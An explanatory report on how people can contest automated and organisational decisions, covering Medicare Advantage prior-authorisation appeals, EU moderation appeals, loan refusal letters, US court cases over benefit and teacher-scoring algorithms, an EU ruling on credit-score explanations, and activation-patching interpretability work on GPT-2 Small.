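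For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. They estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurer should have approved them. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.

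The 13% is far below the 80% of appeals that succeed, so applying the appeal figure to every refusal would be misleading. It also suggests that appeals miss many mistakes, because patients and doctors appealed against only 7.5% of refusals in 2019, according to KFF. Even if every appeal had concerned a real mistake and succeeded, appeals would have corrected only 7.5 of the 13 wrong refusals in every hundred. Insurers did find some of their own errors without an appeal. The comparison is rough, because the 13% covers a week at 15 insurers and the 7.5% covers a year at all of them.

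Refusal and appeal rates also vary with the kind of care. Two reports by the HHS Office of Inspector General examined requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) combines their figures. The last column here is the product of the two before it.

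| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Patients won nearly every appeal over nursing facilities but only about a third of those over long-term care hospitals. The shares of all refusals that were reversed differ much less. Hospital appeals may have succeeded less often because people appealed twice as large a share of those refusals, and so probably included more weak cases. The initial refusal delayed care by five or six days on average, and winning an appeal doesn't undo that delay.

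### Why insurers reverse so many refusals

The inspector general takes the 95% as a sign that insurers had refused some patients care they needed, and worries about the refusals that nobody appealed. Insurers sent half of the nursing facility requests to naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. naviHealth refused 14% of those requests, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves, and insurers reversed 97% of its refusals that were appealed.

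KFF suggests another possible reason for reversals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the insurer's public quality rating suffers if that reviewer disagrees. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore find it cheaper to refuse freely and reverse any refusal that is appealed. Its reversal rate would then depend on the consequences of upholding a refusal as well as on how many refusals were wrong.

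Figures for 2025 give this some support. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares Medicare Advantage with Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplace. In the latter two, upheld refusals don't go automatically to an outside medical reviewer. The large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace. Centene, which sells plans in all three, reversed more than 90% in Medicare Advantage and 54% in the marketplace. But the patients and treatments differ between markets, and UnitedHealth reversed 81% in Medicaid without the threat of automatic review.

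The reversal rates for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) are calculated differently, so the fall doesn't show that appeals became harder to win. The 2024 figure counts all appeals together, while the 2025 figure covers non-urgent requests to six insurers and weights each insurer by its number of members. If two insurers have the same number of members, and one reverses its decision in 900 of 1,000 appeals and the other in 40 of 100, the reversal rate is 85% when all appeals are counted together but 65% when weighted by members.

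### What refusal letters reveal, and how much is AI

Since 1 January 2026, insurers have had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*. The inspector general's 2019 sample suggests that patients might not always be able to use these reasons to contest a refusal. Some insurers had applied conditions that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. A letter giving that reason would be accurate and easy to understand, but only someone who knew the rules would recognise it as a ground for appeal. Other insurers had blamed missing documents when reviewers found the patient's records sufficient. The doctor who sent the records could spot that mistake far more easily than the patient.

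That may be why people often leave an appeal to whoever is treating them. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* describes John, a man in his early sixties who had operations on both shoulders a year apart. His insurer paid for all his physiotherapy after the first operation but refused to pay after the second. He planned to have his physiotherapist resubmit the request. His own earlier treatment gave him an unusually good comparison. But as Freiesleben and colleagues showed with loans, inconsistent treatment of two similar cases doesn't establish which decision was wrong.

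None of the appeal totals separates refusals by software from refusals by people. The best evidence on insurers' use of AI comes from a survey of 93 companies by 16 state regulators, summarised in Humphreys's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025). Of the 76 companies that sold major medical plans to individuals, 52 reported AI for approving prior authorisation requests and only nine for denying them. These counts overstate AI use. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), they include companies that were only exploring the idea, and the regulators counted fairly simple statistical formulas as AI. The survey also left out Medicare Advantage.

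These answers would fit an insurer that approves easy requests automatically and gives the rest to its staff. Its software could still influence refusals by choosing which requests staff review, but a staff member would have written the reason in the letter. Many mistakes don't involve a model. The inspector general also sampled 250 refusals to pay for treatment and found that 18% of the requests met the rules. Most of those errors were caused by staff mistakes, such as overlooking a document, or by incorrectly programmed or updated computer systems. An explanation of how a model weighs its inputs would not have exposed the overlooked document.

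Better figures may come from a bill in Congress that would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approved and refused using technology such as AI. Since January 2026, the government has also been testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in six states, for selected services in traditional Medicare, the part run without private insurers. Traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of the few requests it reviewed in 2024. In 2022, the last year with comparable appeal figures, it reversed 28.7% of the refusals that people appealed.

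### Moderation decisions in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users of online platforms more complete rights than most refused patients or borrowers have. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send a clear and specific statement of reasons that cites the law or term of service the user broke. The user can complain to the platform for free and can also take the dispute to an independent body. The European Commission has published anonymised statements in a searchable database since September 2023.

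Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026), so about 30% of complaints succeeded. As with the insurers, this rate covers only contested decisions, so it isn't the share of all decisions that were wrong. Fifty million reversals would be 5% of one billion decisions but 0.5% of ten billion. The Commission presents the reversals as a success for users' rights, which they are for the people who got their posts or accounts back, but they are also decisions that the platforms themselves came to regard as wrong.

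Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which just over 3,300 were within its remit. Pingen puts the number of cases reviewed by all such bodies at more than 1,800, a figure that must leave out many disputes or cover a shorter time. On any count, only a tiny fraction of complaints reach these bodies.

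Users who appeal to the centre usually win. It overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions covered in its first report, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). But people who find an outside body and fill in its forms are unlikely to be typical, and the centre complained that platforms did little to tell users about it.

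The reviewers also often lack the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about suspended accounts as well as posts. Its *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, shows that platforms didn't supply the content needed to judge the suspension in the vast majority of account cases. The share of cases in which platforms send content has stopped rising, and a user locked out of an account may have no copy to send. If the user wins by default when a platform sends nothing, a high reversal rate partly measures how often platforms fail to send content. If the centre closes such cases without a finding, the user gets no review at all. Either way, a well-written statement of reasons doesn't help much, because the reviewers can't compare it with what the user posted.

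In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues used 2025 data from several of these bodies and similarly concluded that the system already helps people but is held back by platforms that don't take part fully or share information. They propose stronger incentives, shared technical systems and ways for platforms to learn from the outcomes. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, itself a dispute body, so they have an interest in the system's growth, but the Appeals Centre's complaint about missing content is consistent with their findings.

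### Whether an explanation changes what people do next

Content moderation also leaves a public record of how people behave after a decision, which lending and insurance seldom do. If explanations teach people the rules, users who learn why a moderator removed a post should break fewer rules afterwards. In 2019, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied removal explanations on Reddit, where thousands of discussion forums have their own rules and volunteer moderators. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) describes the earlier research as showing that explanations make users less likely to break rules later.

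This is encouraging because it concerns what real users did, whereas most of the experiments on explanations recorded answers to a questionnaire. It has other possible causes, though. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) cites Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert for the finding that explanations can encourage people to keep taking part, but adds that it is unclear whether users have accepted the rules or learned to get round them. A user told that a filter had caught a particular word could obey the rule or misspell the word, and either would reduce later removals.

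Moderators also choose when to explain. If they explain mainly to newcomers who seem to have made an honest mistake, those users might have behaved better even without an explanation. A fair test would randomly select which users receive an explanation when moderators remove their posts.

The removal itself may also affect users' behaviour. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examined ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Moderators there take a while to delete comments that break the rules, and some users keep commenting in the meantime. The researchers compared what these users wrote before and after the deletion to separate its effect from that of having broken a rule. Users followed the rules better immediately after a deletion, but the researchers found no evidence that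 their behaviour improved in other ways. In a study that compares users before and after an explained removal, some of the apparent effect of the explanation would therefore come from the removal.

Even a well-designed study of this kind would measure compliance, which is a good outcome only if the moderator was right. It would count as a success a user whose post broke no rule but who stopped posting such things after reading the explanation. A more useful test of contestation would compare how many wrongly removed posts users get back with and without an explanation. The DSA's statements of reasons and complaint records could in principle provide the data, if a platform varied the wording of its statements at random and independent reviewers checked a sample of the removals.

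### Loan refusal letters

The refused applicant's letter would probably follow the sample form that comes with Regulation B. According to *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials*, on the legal news site JD Supra, the form lists 23 reasons for refusal and leaves space for one more. A checklist suits the three-input formula, because lenders commonly consider income and time in a job. It suits the neural network much less well, because if the network marked an applicant down for a run of small cash withdrawals, none of the usual reasons would be true.

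The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, dealt with this problem in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders they must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their model is too complex for them to identify those reasons easily. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), it added that ticking a reason on the sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was one of the principal ones for the refusal.

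The CFPB withdrew both circulars and dozens of other documents on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The statute and Regulation B still require specific principal reasons, so a lender using a neural network has the same duty as before but no longer has the regulator's explanation of how to meet it. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a page from the consumer law organisation NCLC, directs readers to a separate guide on the "continued vitality" of 67 of the withdrawn documents.

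Two other withdrawals on the same day matter more to the refused applicant, because her problem is a wrong figure. One document covered what credit reporting agencies must show people from their files, and the other covered how they must investigate a dispute. The underlying statute still applies here too, so she can still dispute a mistake in her credit report. But if the report correctly gives 10%, the lender made the mistake, and a dispute with the agency won't help her.

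A lender that denies credit must disclose its actual reasons even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan, according to the official commentary on Regulation B quoted by CDIA, a trade body for the credit reporting industry. This rule does less for applicants than for regulators trying to catch lenders that use odd or discriminatory data, for whom a true but baffling reason is better evidence than a plausible false one.

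American lenders produce no appeal figures comparable to those of Medicare Advantage insurers, because Regulation B requires lenders to give borrowers reasons but not an appeal. A lender could send letters that accurately explain its refusals for years without anyone learning how many of those refusals were wrong.

### What organisations publish about their decisions

Organisations can also explain themselves to the public by publishing how often they refuse people and how often they reverse those decisions. The US government now requires this of many health insurers, partly so that people can compare plans before buying. Insurers had to post their first figures, for 2025, by 31 March 2026, and KFF's attempt to collect them also tests whether they are useful.

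KFF looked for the figures of the nine largest insurers on the federal marketplace and found all but CVS's. Most insurers had not used the government's optional template, and some reported their response times in hours and others in days. Some gave only a national figure, from which a buyer in Texas could learn little about refusals there.

The main weakness is that insurers have to publish percentages but not the numbers behind them. An insurer that reversed 0% of appeals may have rejected hundreds or received none. A low refusal rate can also mislead. Suppose two insurers with similar memberships each refuse 50 requests in a year. One requires prior authorisation for almost everything and receives 1,000 requests, so it refuses 5%. The other requires it only for a few doubtful treatments and receives 250, so it refuses 20%. KFF saw this pattern in earlier Medicare Advantage data, where insurers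 with very different refusal rates refused about the same number of requests per member.

Some insurers also stop requiring approval requests from doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. This saves those doctors time but raises the insurer's refusal rate, because the remaining requests come from doctors who are refused more often. A buyer who doesn't know about the exemptions could therefore choose the wrong plan, and in earlier KFF research a quarter of insured adults had trouble with the terms their insurer used. KFF suggests that intermediaries could collect and explain the figures, much as case managers explained refusals to housing applicants in Boston.

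In July 2026 the government told insurers that figures don't count as public if visitors can't reach them by navigating a website normally, and that it expects insurers to give the numbers as well as the percentages. A proposed rule would make the numbers compulsory and add the share of requests that insurers still refuse after an appeal, but it would not require a breakdown by type of treatment. Without one, a patient choosing a plan couldn't have learned that insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, a figure that came from the inspector general.

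## Court and public-benefit cases

Appeal figures show how many refusals an organisation reverses, but rarely what was wrong with them. Lawsuits can show more, because a court can order an organisation to hand over its records and make its staff answer questions under oath, a stage American lawyers call discovery. In two of the four main cases below, discovery exposed errors not mentioned in any letter.

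Most of the American claims relied on due process, the constitutional rule that the government must give people reasons and a fair chance to respond before it takes away something they have a legal claim to, such as a benefit or a job under contract. The rule doesn't bind private lenders, so the refused loan applicant couldn't use it.

### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho pays for care at home for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. Its health department sets a yearly budget for each of them. In July 2011 the department sent notices that cut people's budgets and claimed that the reasons were trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that challenged the cuts.

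The system turned out to be a formula much like the lender's. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, an assessor interviewed the disabled person and usually a relative or guardian, and ticked boxes on a six-page form. Software then started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements, which made $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

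The department attached the form and the calculation to the notice it sent each person. A participant whose budget had fallen therefore received something close to a complete feature attribution that accurately reflected the formula, but she couldn't tell why her budget had fallen without a comparison with the previous year. If an assessor had changed her need for help with using the toilet from "total support" to "assistance", the calculation would show the lower amount but not that the answer had changed or whose account the assessor had relied on.

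Judge Lynn Winmill rejected three versions of the notice. In 2014 he wrote that one gave people only "the general explanation that several factors may have affected their individual budget", as The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes him. An appeal court agreed in 2015 that people need enough detail to prepare a defence. The third version, in 2016, came closest. It had spaces for the assessor to describe each change, but it used a single tick box for changes the assessor had "observed or verified". An assessor who had relied on someone else's remark could tick the box without explaining anything. Winmill suggested separate boxes and a space to say how the assessor had verified the change.

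The more serious errors were in how the department had built the formula, and no notice would have revealed them. The plaintiffs' lawyers and their expert found them by going through the department's data and questioning its analyst. The department had started with 3,512 participants' records and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nobody in its systems, and others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one listing a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The department argued that this was still a large enough sample. Winmill thought that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and the analyst himself had found one region substantially underrepresented.

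Officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. They knew it needed recalculating every year but had never recalculated it. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the department to stop testing and improving the formula while the lawsuit lasted. Staff had once reconsidered budgets by hand and raised 62% of those they reviewed. As with insurance appeals, these were probably not typical cases.

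Anyone who appealed had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a phrase the department had never defined, and managers who turned people down gave no reasons. The assessor's scoring booklet was also unavailable at hearings, because the publisher held the copyright and wanted to keep it confidential. Assessors copied scores by hand from about 17 pages of the booklet onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

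Few participants could have managed an appeal alone in any case. The same manager testified that the department didn't expect people with developmental disabilities to read the notices by themselves. But 859 participants had neither a guardian nor a close relative living with them, and a service coordinator said that none of her clients could prepare a case without a lot of help. Winmill held that notice and explanation mean little to a disabled person who has to appeal alone. He ordered the department to obtain a commitment from a competent helper for every participant before it confirmed a cut. The order made a legal requirement of the kind of help Karusala and colleagues heard about in Boston, where understanding depended mostly on a case manager.

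The department also had to define its standard, allow the booklet into hearings, and improve and regularly test the formula. Winmill rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face, but he left open whether the cuts might force particular people into institutions.

The win led to less change than promised. A settlement provided for clearer notices and copies of the completed scoring booklets, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The state then considered a replacement tool whose publisher bars benefit recipients from reading its manual, and in 2023 another judge ruled that Idaho could not go along with that restriction (ACLU of Idaho's *Judge Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023)). In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an official who supervises compliance, because the state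 still had no fair system, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas nurses used to decide how many hours of help disabled and elderly people received at home. In 2016 the state gave this job to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their symptoms and needs and assigned each group a set number of hours. The change affected about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) reports that one of them, Bradley Ledgerwood, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although his condition hadn't changed.

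Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, challenged the cuts in two lawsuits, on different grounds. The first was about what the state had told Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had advanced dementia and was fed through a tube. The state had cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. After a three-day trial, a federal judge ordered the state to restore her hours until it explained the specific reasons for the cut in writing (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016)). The state could cut her hours again once it had given proper reasons. It also promised to fix its notices for everybody.

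Ledgerwood and six others brought the second lawsuit in January 2017, arguing that the state had not told the public enough about the algorithm when it adopted the rule. They alleged that their hours had been cut by 43% on average, according to the summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting those hours. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule properly, because the state's public notice had not mentioned the nature and significance of the change (Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*).

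The lawsuit also revealed that the company that installed the program had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people (The Markup (2020)). The officials in charge could hardly have spotted this mistake. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' handout *ARChoices*, the algorithm was 16 pages long, and the director of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they didn't understand it.

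People could have checked their records and still missed this error. Someone with cerebral palsy could have found her diagnosis correctly entered and concluded that everything was in order. With what-if access, she could have run the program with and without the diagnosis. If she had seen little or no change in her hours, she would have had reason to ask why.

The state lost the second case on a procedural point, not because of the mistake or the quality of anyone's explanation. It could therefore try again by following the procedure, and it reissued the method as an emergency rule. A judge blocked the rule and found the state in contempt, but the Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding in 2019 because the rule had not broken the express terms of the earlier order (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019)). After disabled people testified, the legislators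 reviewing the rules approved them but conceded that this was "not the system we want" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*). In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another lawsuit over reduced and terminated care in the same programme (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023)).

### Teacher scores in Houston

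Idaho and Arkansas had their algorithms on paper, but the Houston school district bought its teachers' scores from a software company, SAS, which kept the program secret even from the district. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, explains how SAS's system, EVAAS, scored teachers. The system compared the growth in a teacher's students' test results with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A score from −2 up to −1 was rated "below", and a score under −2 was rated "well below".

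Small differences could therefore change a teacher's rating. Suppose a teacher's students fell 3 points short of average growth. With a standard error of 1.50, she would score −2.00 and be rated "below", but with a standard error of 1.49, she would score −2.01 and drop into the bottom category. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in 2012 it made low scores grounds for not renewing a contract.

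Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of the students who counted towards their scores, with the share of each student's teaching credited to them. The district admitted that teachers couldn't recalculate a score from this. It had never checked the scores or paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the computer code than any teacher would, couldn't reproduce the scores either.

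The teachers' strongest argument was that nobody could find out whether any score was wrong, and the judge, Stephen Smith, did not identify one that was. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over positive drug tests after their urine samples were destroyed. The appeal court had held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. Smith thought the teachers were in a worse position, because scientists agree on how to detect cocaine but not on how to measure good teaching.

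Even if somebody found a mistake, the district would not correct the score promptly. It had told teachers that a correction would require paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's results. Smith concluded that the accuracy of each score depended on the accuracy of all the others, so a teacher would need the data behind every score to check her own. He let the due process claim go forward. In his view, the district could not use a secret scoring method to end teachers' careers, though the method itself could stay secret.

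The teachers lost their other claims. Smith rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to have any rational connection with good teaching, because the constitution lets governments use blunt tools. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed there was good evidence that scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it treated teachers unequally. The case therefore supports a right to check that an organisation has calculated a score correctly, but it doesn't help people who object to the scoring method itself.

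The case never reached trial. The district had already dropped the SAS contract in 2016, and it later agreed to limit its use of such scores and pay $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs, according to the AFT, the national teachers' union. In a statement reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the teachers' side predicted that the district would stop dismissing teachers over these scores because it had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

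### A refused phone contract in Austria

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her lawsuit led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the fullest so far on what an explanation under the GDPR must contain.

The agency told CK her score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic facts about her, a category that includes age and address. The score suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give a better explanation. The agency claimed a trade secret, lost in court in 2019 and supplied nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already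 done enough.

CK went back to court, and the judge appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert listed the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each fact and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also called for the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check that the rest was true. Like the Houston teachers, she could not confirm her own score without seeing other people's. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice whether the law requires these disclosures.

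The Court of Justice held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which of her data it used, give her point of view and contest the decision. It did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula on its own isn't enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step. In the apartment-price experiments, the longer formula didn't help people predict the model's output, which supports the Court on this point.

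If the refused applicant's lender were in the EU and refused her automatically, the ruling would apply to her roughly as follows.

| What she could ask for | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| Which of her data it used | Your income, your card use and your years in your current job |
| The procedure and principles it actually applied | We turn these facts into a score and lend at 60 points or more. Higher card use lowers the score; higher income and longer service raise it. You scored 53 |
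| How far different data would have changed the result, which a court may accept as an explanation | With card use of 16%, you would have scored 60 |
| A copy of her data, under a separate part of the same article | Income 44,000, card use 30%, three years in job |

She needs the last row. The Court said that the right to check whether the data are correct comes from the general right of access to one's data, not from the right to an explanation. A lender could therefore give her a lawful explanation that never mentions the 30% figure, and she would have to know to ask for the data as well. The third row also gives the lender some leeway, because a national court might accept a statement about her income instead.

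The words "actually applied" are a safeguard, since CK's complaint was that the explanation she had been given didn't fit the decision. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from what the agency had told her, the agency must explain the difference. CK can't verify that explanation herself without the formula, but the agency can't refuse disclosure simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. In practice, someone with technical knowledge would have to check the explanation for her.

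The ruling came more than five years after CK won in the Austrian court. The Court of Justice only interprets the law, so it left the Austrian judge to decide what the agency must tell her.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefit

Courts can also be slow to stop failures that affect far more people. From 2016, Australia's welfare agency ran a debt recovery scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the income people reported every fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. Where the two didn't match, it often spread the yearly figure evenly over the year. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed a benefit for six months with no income would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have hidden income while claiming. The agency's letters asked people to confirm or correct their income without making clear that the supposed debt came from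 an average. Many had to find payslips several years old to clear themselves. In a 2019 Federal Court case, the government conceded that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded back everything they had received, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Its letters often didn't say what the parents had done wrong, and some who asked for their files got largely blacked-out pages. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The authority had used a self-learning model, with nationality among its inputs, to choose which applications staff should check. An accurate account of that model might have helped to prove discrimination, but a parent accused of fraud would first have needed to know which document was missing.

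### Formulas and learned models

The Dutch model is the only system here that resembles the machine learning systems studied in most research on explanations, and it didn't make the final decisions. The four main cases concerned formulas, fixed rules and a statistical model. Some, but not all, of the evidence that worked against them would also work against a neural network.

| Case | Kind of system | Evidence against it | The same evidence against a neural network |
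|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Formula that adds and subtracts sums of money | Faulty records behind the formula | Would work, if the court ordered disclosure of the training data |
| Arkansas | Rules that sort people into groups | Mishandling of two medical conditions | Hard to see in the weights, but running files with and without a diagnosis could reveal it |
| Houston | Statistical model with many layers of calculation | An expert's failure to reproduce the scores | An expert with the network and the data could probably reproduce them, so the objection might disappear |
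| Austria | Credit score calculated from personal facts | An explanation that contradicted the decision | Would work, and needs no access to the network |

Houston is the most interesting of these cases because its system was the hardest to understand and the teachers won by showing that nobody could check it. They lost on whether the system judged teachers well. A lender using a neural network could meet the first objection by letting an expert rerun the network on the applicant's data. Getting the same score would show that the lender had run its model properly, but not that the model judges people well.

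None of the American judges had to decide whether a system satisfies due process if it is fully disclosed but too complicated for anyone to understand. Winmill came close when he demanded regular testing, which doesn't depend on reading the formula, so a court could also order it for a neural network. In Europe, the Court of Justice held that complexity doesn't excuse a failure to explain, but it didn't say how a company should describe the "principles" of a model when even its builders can't state them. Counterfactuals are the most likely answer, since the Court mentioned them and they work on any model.

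### Cases that never find a lawyer

These four cases are not a fair sample of wrong decisions, or even of people who objected to one. The Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers worked for four years before the court awarded them $400,234 in interim fees, which did not cover their work on the motions then pending. In Houston, the union's president identified twelve members with permanent contracts whom the district had targeted over low scores. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without a termination hearing, so no hearing examiner reviewed their scores.

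In Arkansas, if 47% of some 8,000 recipients lost hours, as figures from Legal Aid and the Associated Press imply, about 3,800 people had a reason to seek help. Legal Aid's handout reports that around 100 people had come to it in the past year, fewer than 3% of those affected. Most of them had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of it. Legal Aid infers that the most severely disabled people suffered most. That may be true, but people who lose half their care have more reason to call a lawyer than people who lose an hour, so Legal Aid would have seen the worst cases even if the cuts had fallen evenly.

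Lawyers also have good reason to prefer errors that they can prove once for many clients. In Idaho, sixteen people represented all 3,600 participants because the same formula and notices affected everyone. The wrong figure for card use is only in the refused applicant's file, so a lawyer who took her case would be working for one client over one loan. CK is a rare exception, having spent years in court over a contract worth €10 a month.

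## Turning findings about a model's internals into plain language

Even the builders of a neural network may be unable to state the principles it applies. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those principles by studying the network's internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Somebody then has to put the result into words that someone who has been refused a loan can use.

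Suppose a lender uses a neural network to assess applications and tells a refused applicant, "Our model turned you down because it found signs of money trouble in your file." For her to rely on this explanation in an appeal, it has to be true. It also has to be complete, or the lender can reply that it would have refused her for another reason anyway. And it has to be the only explanation the evidence allows, or the lender's expert can offer a different one that fits equally well.

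### Finding the parts that matter

When a model processes text, each of its parts computes numbers called activations. Software can record all of them, but the recording doesn't show which ones affected the output. Researchers often test this with activation patching, in which they copy one part's activations from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes.

Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, gives a small worked example. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million weights, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale measured how strongly it prefers the right name:

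difference = score for Mary − score for John

Over 50 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.36, which means that the model considered the right name about 29 times as likely as the other. With the names swapped, the average was −3.53. Mahale then ran the model on the swapped sentences, replaced one part's activations with those from the original sentences, and calculated

effect = (patched difference − swapped difference) ÷ (original difference − swapped difference)

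An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that it restored the original answer completely.

The parts here were attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. GPT-2 Small has 144 of them. L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) had the largest effect, 17.4%. Patching it moved the difference from −3.53 to about −2.33, so the wrong name still scored higher. The six largest effects add up to 61.4%.

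| Heads | What they do | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| L9H9, L9H6 | Copy a name into the answer | 23.7% |
| L8H10, L7H3 | Discourage copying of the name that appears twice | 22.6% |
| L10H6, L10H0 | Copy a name as a backup | 15.1% |
| All six | | 61.4% |

Mahale took the roles from earlier research by Wang and colleagues on the same task. The total may count some effects twice, because Mahale measured each head separately, and heads in layers 7 and 8 can work by changing what later heads do.

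Patching results also depend on how researchers alter the text and what they measure, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Swapping the names can reveal heads that tell Mary from John, but not heads that recognise that a name should come next, because both versions need a name. If the lender patched between the applicant's file and a copy with lower card use, it would find the parts of the model that respond to card use, but could miss the parts that respond to anything else that counted against her.

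### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To check whether the six heads explain the prediction, Mahale used two measures from research on explanations that highlight words in a text.

sufficiency = sum of the cited heads' contributions ÷ original difference

comprehensiveness = 1 − (difference with the cited heads switched off ÷ original difference)

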